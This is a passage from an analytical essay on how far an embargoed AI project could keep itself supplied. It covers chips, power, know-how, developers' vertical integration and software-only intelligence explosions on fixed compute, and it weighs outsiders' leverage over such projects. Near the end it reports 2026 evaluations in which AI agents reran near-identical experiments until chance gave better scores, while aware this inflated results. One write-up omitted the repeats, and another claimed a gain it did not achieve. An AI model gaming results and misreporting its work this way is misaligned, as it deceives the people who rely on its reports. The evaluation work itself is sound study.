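The same 50 tonnes would last far longer if the factory only had to maintain itself, not grow. If a fifth of its machinery wore out each year, it would have to replace 20 tonnes annually, including one tonne of electronics. The stockpile would then last fifty years if the parts didn't decay in storage. Stockpiling can therefore get a project past the survival threshold much more easily than past the growth threshold.

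The closure figure also depends on the unit. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that what counts as a "part" depends on context, since a modern jet has more than 200,000 unique parts, but a device that assembled itself from single atoms would need at most 92 kinds. An AI project's chips weigh almost nothing compared with the building around them, yet they make up much of the cost. An honest assessment states whether its percentage refers to mass, cost or number of parts, and names what is missing.

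We can't use the lunar plans to estimate how soon an AI project might close its own gap. Metzger and colleagues assumed in their spreadsheet model that within a few decades robots would build chipmaking machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. They also accepted early chips with fewer transistors than Earth's. Such chips may be good enough to steer an excavator, but an AI project sells or uses computation itself, so it would need many more of them and much more power.

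### How much output a missing input takes away

Most inputs are easier to replace than a robot's electronics but harder to replace than one brand of pump. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*. When it is near zero, other inputs can hardly make up for a missing one.

A standard formula treats this elasticity as constant. Let output before the cutoff be 1. Let c be the input's share of total cost, x the fraction of its supply that remains and σ the elasticity. If the supply of everything else stays the same, output becomes

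Q = [c · x^r + (1 − c)]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Suppose the supply of an input that accounts for 5% of cost falls by 90%, so that c is 0.05 and x is 0.1. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and x^r is 10. The bracket is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 = 1.45, and output is 1/1.45, or 0.69, a loss of 31%. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula reduces to Q = x^c, which gives 0.89, a loss of 11%.

| Elasticity | Output lost: 5% of cost, 90% of supply gone | Output lost: 1% of cost, 90% of supply gone | Output lost: 5% of cost, all supply gone |
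|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 11% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 8% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 83% | 100% |

An input's cost is a fair guide to its importance when substitution is easy, but almost no guide when substitution is very hard. At an elasticity of 0.1, the project loses more than 80% of its output whether the input accounts for 5% of its costs or 1%. The last column shows how a project can have 95% closure by cost and still depend completely on outsiders. If the elasticity is 1 or less, losing all of the other 5% stops production. A small leak in an embargo therefore helps the project a great deal, since even a tenth of the usual supply can maintain most of its output at an elasticity of 0.5.

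"Output" here must mean whatever the input goes into. If a project loses 90% of its supply of new chips, the formula applies to the servers it can add, while its installed compute keeps working.

The elasticity is hard to choose. Economists usually estimate it from ordinary price changes, which are poor evidence about the sudden loss of nearly all supply. Past purchases may also make substitution look harder than it is. Ordinary buyers avoid factory-grown quartz because of its price, but an embargoed wafer maker could switch to it with little effect on the cost of the finished chip. Substitution also gets easier with time. In the first week engineers have to work with existing designs, but over several years they can redesign a machine around a missing part. An assessor should therefore use a low elasticity for the first months and a higher one for later years, and check whether changing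 either figure changes the conclusion.

### People as an input

The list also needs to include the people the project depends on. Cotra would like someone to replace her guess of tens of millions of people with a map of the whole production stack. In her conversation with Lee, she suggests asking how much of the physical work at TSMC and in each step of power production is already automated, and recording which tasks humans do and which robots do. Both expect the spread of physical automation to be informative, although Lee would watch humanoid robots in particular.

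Their interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that any such map has to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy, which is hard because someone also has to mine the ores and organise the transport. The result depends heavily on where one draws the line. For example, a copper mine with 1,000 workers might sell 1% of its copper to the AI industry. If we divide the workers in proportion to sales, AI needs ten of them. But ten people can't run the mine, which might need several hundred workers to stay open even if the AI industry were its only customer.

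Counting in proportion measures how much human labour AI uses now. To find how many people a cut-off project would need, the assessor has to count the smallest crew that could keep each necessary site open, then ask whether the project could do without the site.

Globaia has published an interactive map of the AI supply chain with about 400 sites, including mines, factories and company headquarters. It distinguishes flows of material, equipment, designs, power, data and services, marks the points in the chain that are subject to export controls, and identifies the twenty riskiest by a fragility score. A head-count could start from a map like this by assigning a minimum crew to each site. But ASML alone has many more than 400 suppliers, so the count would probably be much too low.

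### Could a project relearn what its suppliers know?

Know-how is the easiest input to overlook because it rarely appears on an invoice. In NASA's terms, it belongs to information closure. Freitas and Merkle consider full information closure possible because computer viruses already copy themselves without help. That is weak evidence about a chip factory, since a virus is more like the robot with the fuse. It spreads through computers that others have built and keep running.

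Lee estimates that restarting deserted fabs might take decades, because textbooks leave out details that thousands of people in Taiwan know, such as the settings one particular machine needs to avoid a certain fault. Heninger adds in an essay for AI Impacts that engineers learn much of this through apprenticeship and experience, and that other organisations have found it difficult to copy.

Cotra replies that AI developers will already have trained their systems on this knowledge, because automating a Taiwanese technician's work would be profitable. Cotra also argues that future systems may learn so efficiently that they can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

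Lee questioned the profit motive. Fabs have probably automated most of their routine tasks already, so the remaining staff largely repair machines, and replacing them might save some salaries without making the fab much faster. Collier answered that a shortage of trained people comes up whenever Americans discuss bringing chipmaking home. Cotra added that TSMC was not expanding fast enough for the demand she expected, so anything that helped open new fabs would be valuable. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but suspected that the obstacle might be the expertise that Taiwanese engineers find hard to write down. If so, an AI developer would have the most trouble collecting the knowledge most valuable to it.

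Cotra's first reply depends on when the cutoff comes. AI systems can learn from technicians only while the technicians are at work and their employer is willing to share the records. A project that loses access to TSMC before that learning happens gains nothing from what TSMC's own systems may learn later.

The slowness of chipmaking weakens her second reply. If a wafer takes six months to become a finished chip, and a mistake at an early step shows up only at the end, then twenty corrections made one after another take ten years, however intelligent the engineer. Fabs can shorten this by testing single steps and trying many variants at once, and a better engineer needs fewer attempts. Lee's estimate of decades is therefore plausible for people starting from textbooks, but probably too pessimistic for the AI systems Cotra expects ten years from now. Lee's case is stronger for a cutoff in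 the next few years.

Most embargoes would leave a project with some know-how beyond what is in textbooks. A state programme with its own older fabs keeps the staff who run them, and may lack only the foreign engineers who service certain machines. A trial is the best evidence of whether a project has the know-how it needs. If it has already run a process for a year without its supplier's help, it has the know-how for that process. An assessor who has only manuals and managers' assurances to go on should assume that the know-how is missing.

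### Yamakawa's list of 21 technologies

In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), Hiroshi Yamakawa, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, tried to list everything AI systems would need to maintain themselves in the physical world. He asked ChatGPT which technologies machines would need to last without human help, then used further dialogue and his own knowledge to produce 21 items in five groups: hardware, resources, sensing, learning and communication. The items include self-repair, spare parts, energy supply, self-replication and ethical judgment.

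Yamakawa then had chatbots rate how hard each item would be to achieve, from 1 (a few months to several years) to 5 (possibly more than a century). They rated each item separately for AI systems with humans on hand, with humans helping remotely, alone on Earth and alone in space. In four of the five runs, three with versions of ChatGPT and one with Google's Gemini, every item became harder as human help decreased, and space was the hardest setting. Self-replication and obtaining resources were among the hardest items. Yamakawa concluded that full independence would probably take more than 100 years at the current level of technology, though human help could shorten this considerably.

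The fifth run, also with Gemini, reversed the order. It rated most items as easiest for AI systems alone in space and implied a timeline of a few decades. Yamakawa looked for reasons this might be right, such as plentiful solar energy and the absence of regulation. A simpler explanation is that the ratings are unreliable, since the same model gave opposite answers to the same question. The agreement among the other four runs is also weak evidence, because chatbots learn from overlapping text and may repeat the same common opinion. Yamakawa warns against trusting the predictions too much but defends them as a starting point for further work.

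The timescales deserve little weight, but the list is a useful check on one drawn up from invoices. It includes self-diagnosis, protection from weather and animals, and the handling of spare parts, which someone tracing the route from quartz to chip could easily forget. But its items vary greatly in size. "Manufacturing and hardware lifecycle management" is one line but includes keeping semiconductor factories running, so an assessor would have to break it into thousands of lines to find where a cutoff would constrain the project.

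## How much AI developers now make for themselves: chips and power

Several AI developers have started making things they used to buy, which is known as vertical integration. They mainly want to save money and avoid shortages, but this also affects what outsiders could withhold from them. By December 2026, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all had chips of their own design in use or in development. Elon Musk's companies were generating much of their own power and had just started building a chip factory.

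### Custom chips

Several AI developers have their own chips: Google has the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon has Trainium, Microsoft has Maia and Meta has MTIA. Liu, in *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, credits Google and Amazon with many years of success with custom chips and describes Anthropic as a relative newcomer. All of them want to depend less on Nvidia, which has 85% of the market, according to Forkast.

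Designing an advanced AI chip costs roughly half a billion dollars, according to ARY News' *Anthropic weighs building its own AI chips, sources say*. That is about 3% of what Musk plans to spend on the first phase of his factory, which explains why many developers design chips and hardly any try to make them. Developers often have help even with the design, as Google does with the TPU and Meta with MTIA, both from the American chip company Broadcom.

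OpenAI has also chosen Broadcom, and the two companies plan to install custom chips that will draw 10 gigawatts, starting in the second half of 2026, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI taps Broadcom to build its first AI processor*. Forkast gives 2027 as the date for the chip. Maginative's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips* reports that the companies aim to finish by 2029, and that OpenAI was using just over 2 gigawatts when they announced the deal in late 2025. OpenAI won't etch the transistors itself, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, wants the company to control every stage from that etching to the model's output. Broadcom will manage the manufacturing, and IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI and Broadcom in $10B deal to make custom AI chips* names TSMC as the third partner.

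Anthropic has reduced its dependence differently, by running its Claude models on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a long-term deal with Google and Broadcom in April for about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs, starting in 2027. Anthropic's own chip is at an early stage. The company has held talks with Samsung about making it, but in July The Next Web described the choice of manufacturer as still open.

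If Nvidia stopped selling to Anthropic, Anthropic could move work to Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Switching chips would not protect it against the loss of TSMC, because the same few manufacturers supply all three designers. As Cotra told Lee, companies have taken over chip design to varying extents, but TSMC remains the bottleneck for fabrication. Engineers also design each chip for one factory's process, so moving a design from TSMC to Samsung would mean redoing much of the work.

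### Musk's chip factory

Musk announced a chip factory called Terafab in March 2026, a month after his rocket company, SpaceX, bought his AI developer, xAI. He wants to make processors and memory and package them together in one place. Fortune (2026) reported that he expected xAI to use the vast majority of the chips, with others going into Tesla's cars and humanoid robots. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026), the first phase will cost more than $16.8 billion and create 3,000 jobs.

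SpaceX and Tesla expect to need more than a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of computing, which exceeds the world's present supply, according to ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026). xAI's data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee, provide about one gigawatt.

Very little of the factory exists yet. Graves (2026), in *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance*, reported on 3 December that SpaceX had filed permits and that its construction window was opening. Peddie, in *Tesla, SpaceX bet big on Terafab*, writes that a pilot line at Tesla's Texas factory is scheduled to make small batches by early 2027, with the main site's first chips due in late 2027 and volume production in 2028. Peddie also cites a New York Times analysis of more than 600 of Musk's predictions and commitments, which found that he had delivered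 fewer than one in five as promised.

Terafab would replace TSMC as xAI's manufacturer, but only with a great deal of outside help:

- **Process.** Musk plans to license Intel's 14A process, the detailed recipe for making the chips. In Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says his TeraFab facilities will use Intel's 14A process technology*, he describes it as not yet complete. TSMC will not license its own technology but might help to build and maintain the plant in return for space there, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026). Musk rejected rumours that TSMC would take over and wants to run the factory himself, as Shilov (2026), in *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*, reported.
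- **Machines.** ASML shipped only 48 EUV machines in 2025 and had committed its output through 2027 to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, an analyst at the research firm Yole Group told EE Times. By October, HardverFokusz.hu reports, Terafab had begun ordering equipment from ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. An order doesn't move a buyer to the front of the queue. Futurum's *Can Intel Foundry’s Advanced Packaging Bring the Terafab Vision to the Stars?* concludes that Terafab must either displace existing buyers or wait for ASML to expand.
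- **Memory.** Andrew Lu, a securities analyst in Taiwan, thinks Terafab will probably have to license memory technology from South Korea, according to techsoda, in *Terafab Partnership*.
- **Packaging.** SpaceX has a head start here. It already packages chips at Bastrop, Texas, where it was planning an expansion worth more than $280 million in 2025, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund Grant To SpaceX* (2025).

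SpaceX warns in its *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its 2026 stock market listing, that Terafab may not succeed and that neither Tesla nor Intel has to remain in the project. Prospectuses list even unlikely risks, so the warning is not a forecast. More telling, SpaceX expects to keep buying a significant portion of its computing hardware from others and has no long-term contracts with its chip suppliers. It buys processors one purchase order at a time, so a supplier could stop supplying it by refusing the next order.

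### Power on site

Musk's companies have gone much further in supplying their own electricity than in making their own chips. When xAI began building its Colossus data centre in Memphis, the site had a grid connection of only 8 megawatts. The company installed dozens of gas turbines, and the first computers were running after 122 days, according to Latitude Media. SpaceX compares this with an industry norm of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site, but xAI saved time by using an existing factory building.

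WIRED reported that Colossus II, the second Memphis project, had 46 portable turbines by the spring of 2026, including 19 that xAI had added within two months. SpaceX has committed more than $2.8 billion to further turbines. Musk also bought APR Energy in May for around $1 billion. The company owns more than a gigawatt of mobile turbines and says it can start them up in as little as 30 days. Its website lists 375 megawatts supplied to "the largest AI training system in the U.S.", a title SpaceX claims for its own data centres.

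Musk himself, not SpaceX, bought APR, and Tesla is a separate company. An assessor must therefore decide whether to treat Musk's businesses as one AI project. They count as one as long as he controls them all and they cooperate. A court order or a shareholder revolt at one of them could turn an internal supplier into an outside one.

Terafab is to have a private grid. Peddie describes on-site gas plants that will bypass the Texas grid, with batteries to absorb sudden changes in demand. A company connected to Musk has also bought the water rights to a nearby reservoir. SpaceX says it completed the first gigawatt-scale installation of Tesla's Megapack batteries in 2026. Batteries can power a data centre through a short interruption, but they need another power source to charge them.

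Other developers also burn gas on site, mostly to supply power until they are connected to the grid. In early 2025, APR installed four turbines, totaling about 100 megawatts, for a large American AI company that it did not name. Natural gas fuel cells would replace the turbines but still need the pipeline. A nuclear power contract avoids gas, but another company controls the reactor, much as a cloud provider controls the chips it rents out.

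A company that generates its own power with gas turbines depends on its gas supplier instead of an electricity supplier. Some of APR's turbines can burn other fuels, so xAI could in principle keep a reserve. But a gigawatt of turbines running at 35% efficiency would burn about 7 million litres of diesel a day, or more than 200 tanker trucks' worth. In the terms used earlier, *b* for fuel would probably be days, or at most weeks.

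New turbines are also slow to arrive. Rallies' *Solaris Energy Infrastructure Adds 900 MW Capacity, Secures $300 M Credit Facility* reports that one power company bought 30 turbine delivery slots in March 2026, for machines due between early 2027 and 2029. Manufacturers probably have few turbines to spare if companies are buying places in the queue. Musk avoided part of the wait by buying a company that already had its turbines.

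Finally, the turbines need permits. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April, alleging that it had operated 27 turbines illegally, according to Gizmodo's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Nearly $3 Billion Investment in Gas Turbines*. The Environmental Protection Agency had already found that xAI was breaking federal law, The Decoder reports, and SpaceX acknowledges that injunctions or revoked permits could hurt its AI business. But state regulators have said portable turbines can run for a year without a clean-air permit, and xAI kept adding them after the lawsuit began.

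### What each developer has replaced

In the table, "chipmaking" means contract fabrication (mostly by TSMC), high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Every company that relies on a chip factory also relies on ASML, which supplies the factory.

| Case | Position in late 2026 | Supplier replaced | Supplies still needed from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (TPU) | In use; about 3.5 GW for Anthropic from 2027 | Nvidia, in part | Broadcom's design help; chipmaking |
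| Amazon (Trainium) | In use | Nvidia, in part | Chipmaking |
| Microsoft (Maia) | Has developed its own chips | Nvidia, in part | Chipmaking |
| Meta (MTIA) | Has developed its own chips | Nvidia, in part | Broadcom's design help; chipmaking |
| OpenAI | 10 GW planned by 2029 | Nvidia, in part, once the chips arrive | Broadcom; chipmaking |
| Anthropic | Early design work | None yet | Finished chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia |
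| Terafab, chips | Construction starting; no commercial chips | None yet; TSMC if it succeeds | Intel's process; ASML and other toolmakers; probably memory technology; permits |
| xAI, Memphis area | About 1 GW of computing | Electricity utility, in part | All AI chips; gas; turbines and parts; permits |
| Terafab, power | Gas plants and batteries planned | Texas grid, if completed | Gas; turbines and parts; permits |

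### Less leverage, or leverage in fewer hands

An optimist about integration could read the table as a list of dependencies that will disappear one by one. Nvidia can no longer stop Google from getting AI chips, and the Memphis utility can no longer decide how fast xAI grows. Google and xAI have the money to continue. SpaceX predicts in its prospectus that "the future of AI will be determined by the control of the physical stack", and it is spending accordingly. If Terafab works, a blockade of Taiwan would harm xAI much less than it would today.

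The suppliers that developers have replaced were the easiest to do without. Nvidia had competitors, and a site with a weak grid connection could generate power from gas instead. Nvidia relies on TSMC and three memory makers, which in turn rely on ASML, the only company that makes EUV machines. A developer that builds its own chip factory no longer needs TSMC but has to buy machines from ASML. Custom chips have also created a new shared dependence on Broadcom, which works on the designs of Google, Meta and OpenAI.

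A cutoff further up the supply chain takes longer to have an effect. When a developer makes more of its own supplies, outsiders therefore lose leverage to stop something this year, but they may keep most of their leverage over the next five years. Gas is the exception, because shutting a pipeline takes effect almost at once.

Integration also gives more power to whoever governs the site. Many countries help make the chips that xAI buys today, but Terafab and its power plants would be in one Texas county. The federal government could stop work there with an injunction, and the county could have made the project much less attractive. So far, governments have mostly helped. Grimes County's commissioners voted 4–1 in June to approve a tax abatement, according to Texas Border Business' *SpaceX’s Proposed $55 Billion Terafab Project Moves Forward in Texas*, although nearly 900 of the county's roughly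 30,000 residents had signed a petition for strict pollution controls. Texas added a $30 million grant, and the Federal Trade Commission ended its review of the APR purchase early.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that leverage is moving rather than disappearing. No developer has yet replaced a chip factory, a memory maker or a lithography supplier. The outlook is worse for foreign governments than for Washington. If Terafab succeeds, Taiwan will lose most of its hold over xAI, but the Netherlands and Japan will keep theirs through their toolmakers for as long as the factory needs new machines and service.

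That judgement would change if Terafab shipped its own processors and memory in volume, especially if it then ran for a year without engineers from Intel or the toolmakers. Tesla has hired Gary Jiang, who spent 17 years at Intel and has managed the start-up of large factories, to put the 14A process into operation. Hiring such people is probably the quickest way to acquire the unwritten knowledge that Lee worries about. Such hiring also depends on governments, since SpaceX warns that much of the technical talent it needs is foreign and that changes in immigration law could limit its recruitment.

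### What a company would have to own in order to grow alone

To cross the growth threshold, a company would need a factory for processors, another for memory, and a packaging plant. It would also need to make the machines for these plants, including EUV machines or some substitute, as well as the wafers, chemicals and spare parts. To power them, it would need its own gas field or another source of energy, and a way to make turbines or whatever replaced them. It would need workers or robots for all of this. Terafab as planned covers only processors, memory and packaging, and it will buy the machines. Even China, with the resources of a state, is still trying to replace foreign chip technology.

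The factories alone are expensive and slow to build. Intel's Fab 62 in Chandler, Arizona, is part of a $20 billion expansion. The Phoenix Focal's *Intel Resumes Construction on Fab 62 in Chandler, Targets 2028 Production* (2026) reports that Intel has resumed construction and equipment installation there after a year's pause and expects production by the end of 2028. Intel's first factory in Ohio was due to deliver chips in 2025, but EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel’s Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* (2026) puts the start of operations in 2030 or 2031.

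These dates overstate the minimum build time, because Intel paused Fab 62 over doubts about demand, not technical difficulty. Even so, an experienced chipmaker with a partly built factory is allowing itself about two years. For a newcomer starting from bare ground, an assessor should assume around $20 billion and at least three years for a first factory. Musk's full plan would cost far more. The original Grimes County proposal was for $55 billion, and Futurum cites estimates of $5 trillion to $13 trillion for a terawatt of chips a year.

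Terafab's target of first chips in late 2027 therefore looks much too early. The best argument for the target is how quickly xAI built Colossus, but xAI could buy finished chips and turbines for that project and put them in an existing building. Terafab needs EUV machines, and spending more or working longer hours won't get it machines that ASML has already promised to other customers.

A company that got its chip factory running could keep growing through an embargo for several years, even if it could not make the factory's machines itself. Suppose an embargo stops all deliveries to a developer with one gigawatt of chips, a fifth of which fail each year. Without a factory, it would have about a third of a gigawatt left after five years. Suppose instead that it has a factory that makes half a gigawatt of chips in the first year and 10% less each year after that, as its machines wear out.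 Its stock would rise to about 1.6 gigawatts in the fourth and fifth years and then start to shrink. The developer would have grown for four years under a complete embargo, though it would not have crossed the growth threshold, because it could not sustain that growth. To prevent that growth, outsiders would have to withhold the lithography machines before the factory received them.

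## Whether software progress can continue on the chips already installed

An AI project that cannot get new chips can still improve the software on the old ones. A better training method produces a stronger model from the same amount of computing. In the "nanoGPT speedrun", a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, a method called Muon cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*. Other improvements reduce the computing needed to run a finished model, so the same chips can run more copies of it. The extra copies can do AI research to find further improvements of both kinds.

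If AI systems improve AI software, and those improvements speed up further improvements enough, AI progress will accelerate even on a fixed stock of chips. This is called a software intelligence explosion.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses Epoch AI's estimates that the computing used to train leading models has grown 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms have made each unit of computing three times as productive each year. Together these multiply *effective compute* by nearly 13 a year. Under an embargo, computing would stop growing once the project had moved all the chips it could spare into training. Software would then have to improve about 2.3 times as fast as before to keep effective compute growing at the old pace.

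### Which feedback loops a cutoff breaks

Davidson and colleagues, who wrote the paper for Forethought, describe three loops in which better AI helps to make still better AI.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | After a cutoff of chips and machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI developers | About 3 months to train a new model | Continues |
| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Months to change a factory's process, and many more to print chips | Design continues, but nobody prints the chips |
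| Chip production | Mining, and building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | Stops, unless the project has its own factories and can equip them |

A state programme with its own fabs would keep part of the second loop, since it could manufacture new chip designs on its existing machines. A company that relies on TSMC would lose both hardware loops at once.

The paper puts the chance that progress would accelerate at roughly 50% with the software loop alone, 75% with software and chip technology, and 90% with all three. It calls these estimates very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. On these estimates, a project would still have about even odds of acceleration after a complete hardware cutoff.

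### The condition for acceleration

Let *A* be the level of a project's software, so that when *A* doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. Let *K* be its installed compute. The number of AI researchers the project can run is then proportional to *AK*. A common model of research makes the growth rate of *A* proportional to

(AK)^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers help. It is below 1 if they often duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

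Collecting the powers of *A* gives K^λ × A^(λ−β). Since *K* is fixed, only the second part changes. If λ is larger than β, each improvement in software raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. The condition for acceleration is therefore that r = λ/β exceeds 1. (This *r* has nothing to do with the exponent in the elasticity formula.)

Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. If β is 1, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, times as long as the one before when r is 1.2, and 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as long when r is 0.7.

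| r | First doubling | Second | Tenth | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 7.4 months | 3.2 years | 15 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as productive. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a thousandfold rise in effective compute has recently produced a jump in ability as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A project with r = 1.2 could make such a jump in under three years without new chips.

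### How large r is, and where the gains would end

The best-known estimate of *r*, from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Over that range, the ten doublings in the example above would take between seven months and 61 years. Their work draws heavily on earlier estimates by Epoch AI, which found between 0.8 and 3.5 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research effort in several areas of AI, so the two sets of figures aren't independent evidence.

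The fast end of the range also leaves out the time it takes to train a model. At r = 1.2, the sixth doubling takes three months, about as long as a training run does now. To keep to the schedule after that, the project would have to shorten its training runs or improve models after training, which takes much less time. Epoch AI estimates that selected post-training methods were each equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute.

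Acceleration would eventually end even if *r* started well above 1, because there is a limit to what software can get out of a given chip. Davidson and colleagues assume that developers first train an AI at the level of the best humans with 10²⁹ computing operations. A human brain learns with about 10²⁴, so software could improve by a factor of 10⁵ by matching it. They guess that a further factor of 10⁷ might be possible beyond the brain, for a total of 10¹², or about 40 doublings. (The paper's summary gives 10¹³.) The factor of 10⁵ is at least based on a learner that exists, but the further 10⁷ is close to speculation. In one scenario they find plausible, the software explosion slows down after a factor of only about a thousand.

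### Experiments also need chips

The equation assumes that research depends only on having enough researchers. But AI researchers, like human ones, have to test their ideas, and the tests run on the same chips as the researchers. Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* quotes OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A project under embargo could not buy more chips to make room for both. It could divert chips from serving customers, but it would lose their payments.

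*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes the extreme form of this objection, that progress depends only on the compute available for experiments. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to K^λ × A^(−β), so if *K* is fixed, growth slows as *A* rises. If β = 1 and the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings would take more than 500 years. The paper makes this assumption partly to keep the model simple.

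Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, reply that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need. If the compute needed per experiment falls in proportion as *A* rises, the project can run *AK* experiments, and the equation returns to its earlier form. Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in a full-sized model. Where they can't, each test needs a large part of the project's chips for weeks or months, and adding researchers helps little.

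Economists would use the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute to describe the problem. If the two matter equally at the start, and labour then grows while compute stays fixed, research speeds up as follows.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times as fast | 30 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
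| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 3.7 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in 2025, using data from four leading AI developers. When they counted all research compute alike, labour and compute appeared to be substitutes (elasticity above 1), but when they measured compute relative to the size of the largest models, the two appeared to be complements (below 1).

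We can't tell from developers' budgets which measure is better. If compute and labour were hard to substitute for each other, developers should have spent a shrinking share of their money on compute as chips became cheaper, and they haven't. But the largest models have also grown, so developers have to spend more to run the same number of experiments near full size. An embargo would stop the project from using added chips to grow its largest models, so the number of these experiments it could run would at least not fall.

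Most discussion in 2026 uses an elasticity of 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, a formula borrowed from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Ten times the labour then makes progress 3.5 times as fast if compute is fixed, and ten times as fast if compute also grows tenfold. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute to match. If Anthropic did so, its recent speed is a poor guide to how fast it could progress under an embargo.

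With an elasticity of 1, a project under a supply cutoff would still gain from every additional AI researcher, but much less than if it could also expand its compute. An elasticity of 1 seems the most reasonable assumption for the first tenfold increase in labour, but it is less safe for a thousandfold increase, which is far outside the range of the data.

### Choosing better experiments

A project that can run few experiments can try to choose them better. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, treats this skill as central. It calls the skill "research taste", which includes setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

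In the model, AI first replaces a developer's whole coding staff. This helps less over time because faster coding soon leaves the researchers waiting for experiments. AI then matches the best human researcher's taste, which makes human researchers unnecessary. In the last stage, it improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The fastest simulations involve a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of ability quicker than the last. This happens if taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. It is the r condition with taste in place of numbers. In other simulations, the explosion fizzles out, and the project needs more compute to reach superintelligence.

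With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow full automation of coding within a year, and 43% within three years. Lifland then raised these to 30% and 60%. One main reason was that the model leaves out the automation of hardware research, hardware production and the wider economy. A cutoff would prevent or delay much of that, so the model's original figures fit an embargoed project better. Even those may be too high, because the model also includes growth in the project's compute. Lifland's other main reason would still apply under an embargo, because a project with plenty of AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

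These forecasts date from December 2025, before most of the direct evidence on how well AI does research.

### How well AI did AI research in 2026

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. It had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

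OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and Epoch AI credited it with 15% after adjusting for this and excluding improvements that the rules didn't allow. The method also seems to be copied from older techniques. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed to improve on the existing method, contrary to the claim in its write-up.

Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Sol's write-up omitted the repeats, while Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. A project that relied on such agents would need people to check every result. It would also lose computing time to worthless runs, which matters more when nobody can deliver more chips.

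Newer models probably had SDPO in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the human result, nor did Fable 5 when the testers gave it the paper. So the agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. But the test covers only one innovation, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

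*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar weakness in two further cases. Agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers and did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected the results. METR also found models weaker at judgement than at execution. It asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

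AI nevertheless makes human researchers much faster, especially on work with a measurable goal. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. An embargoed project would want faster scripts because they get more training out of the same chips.

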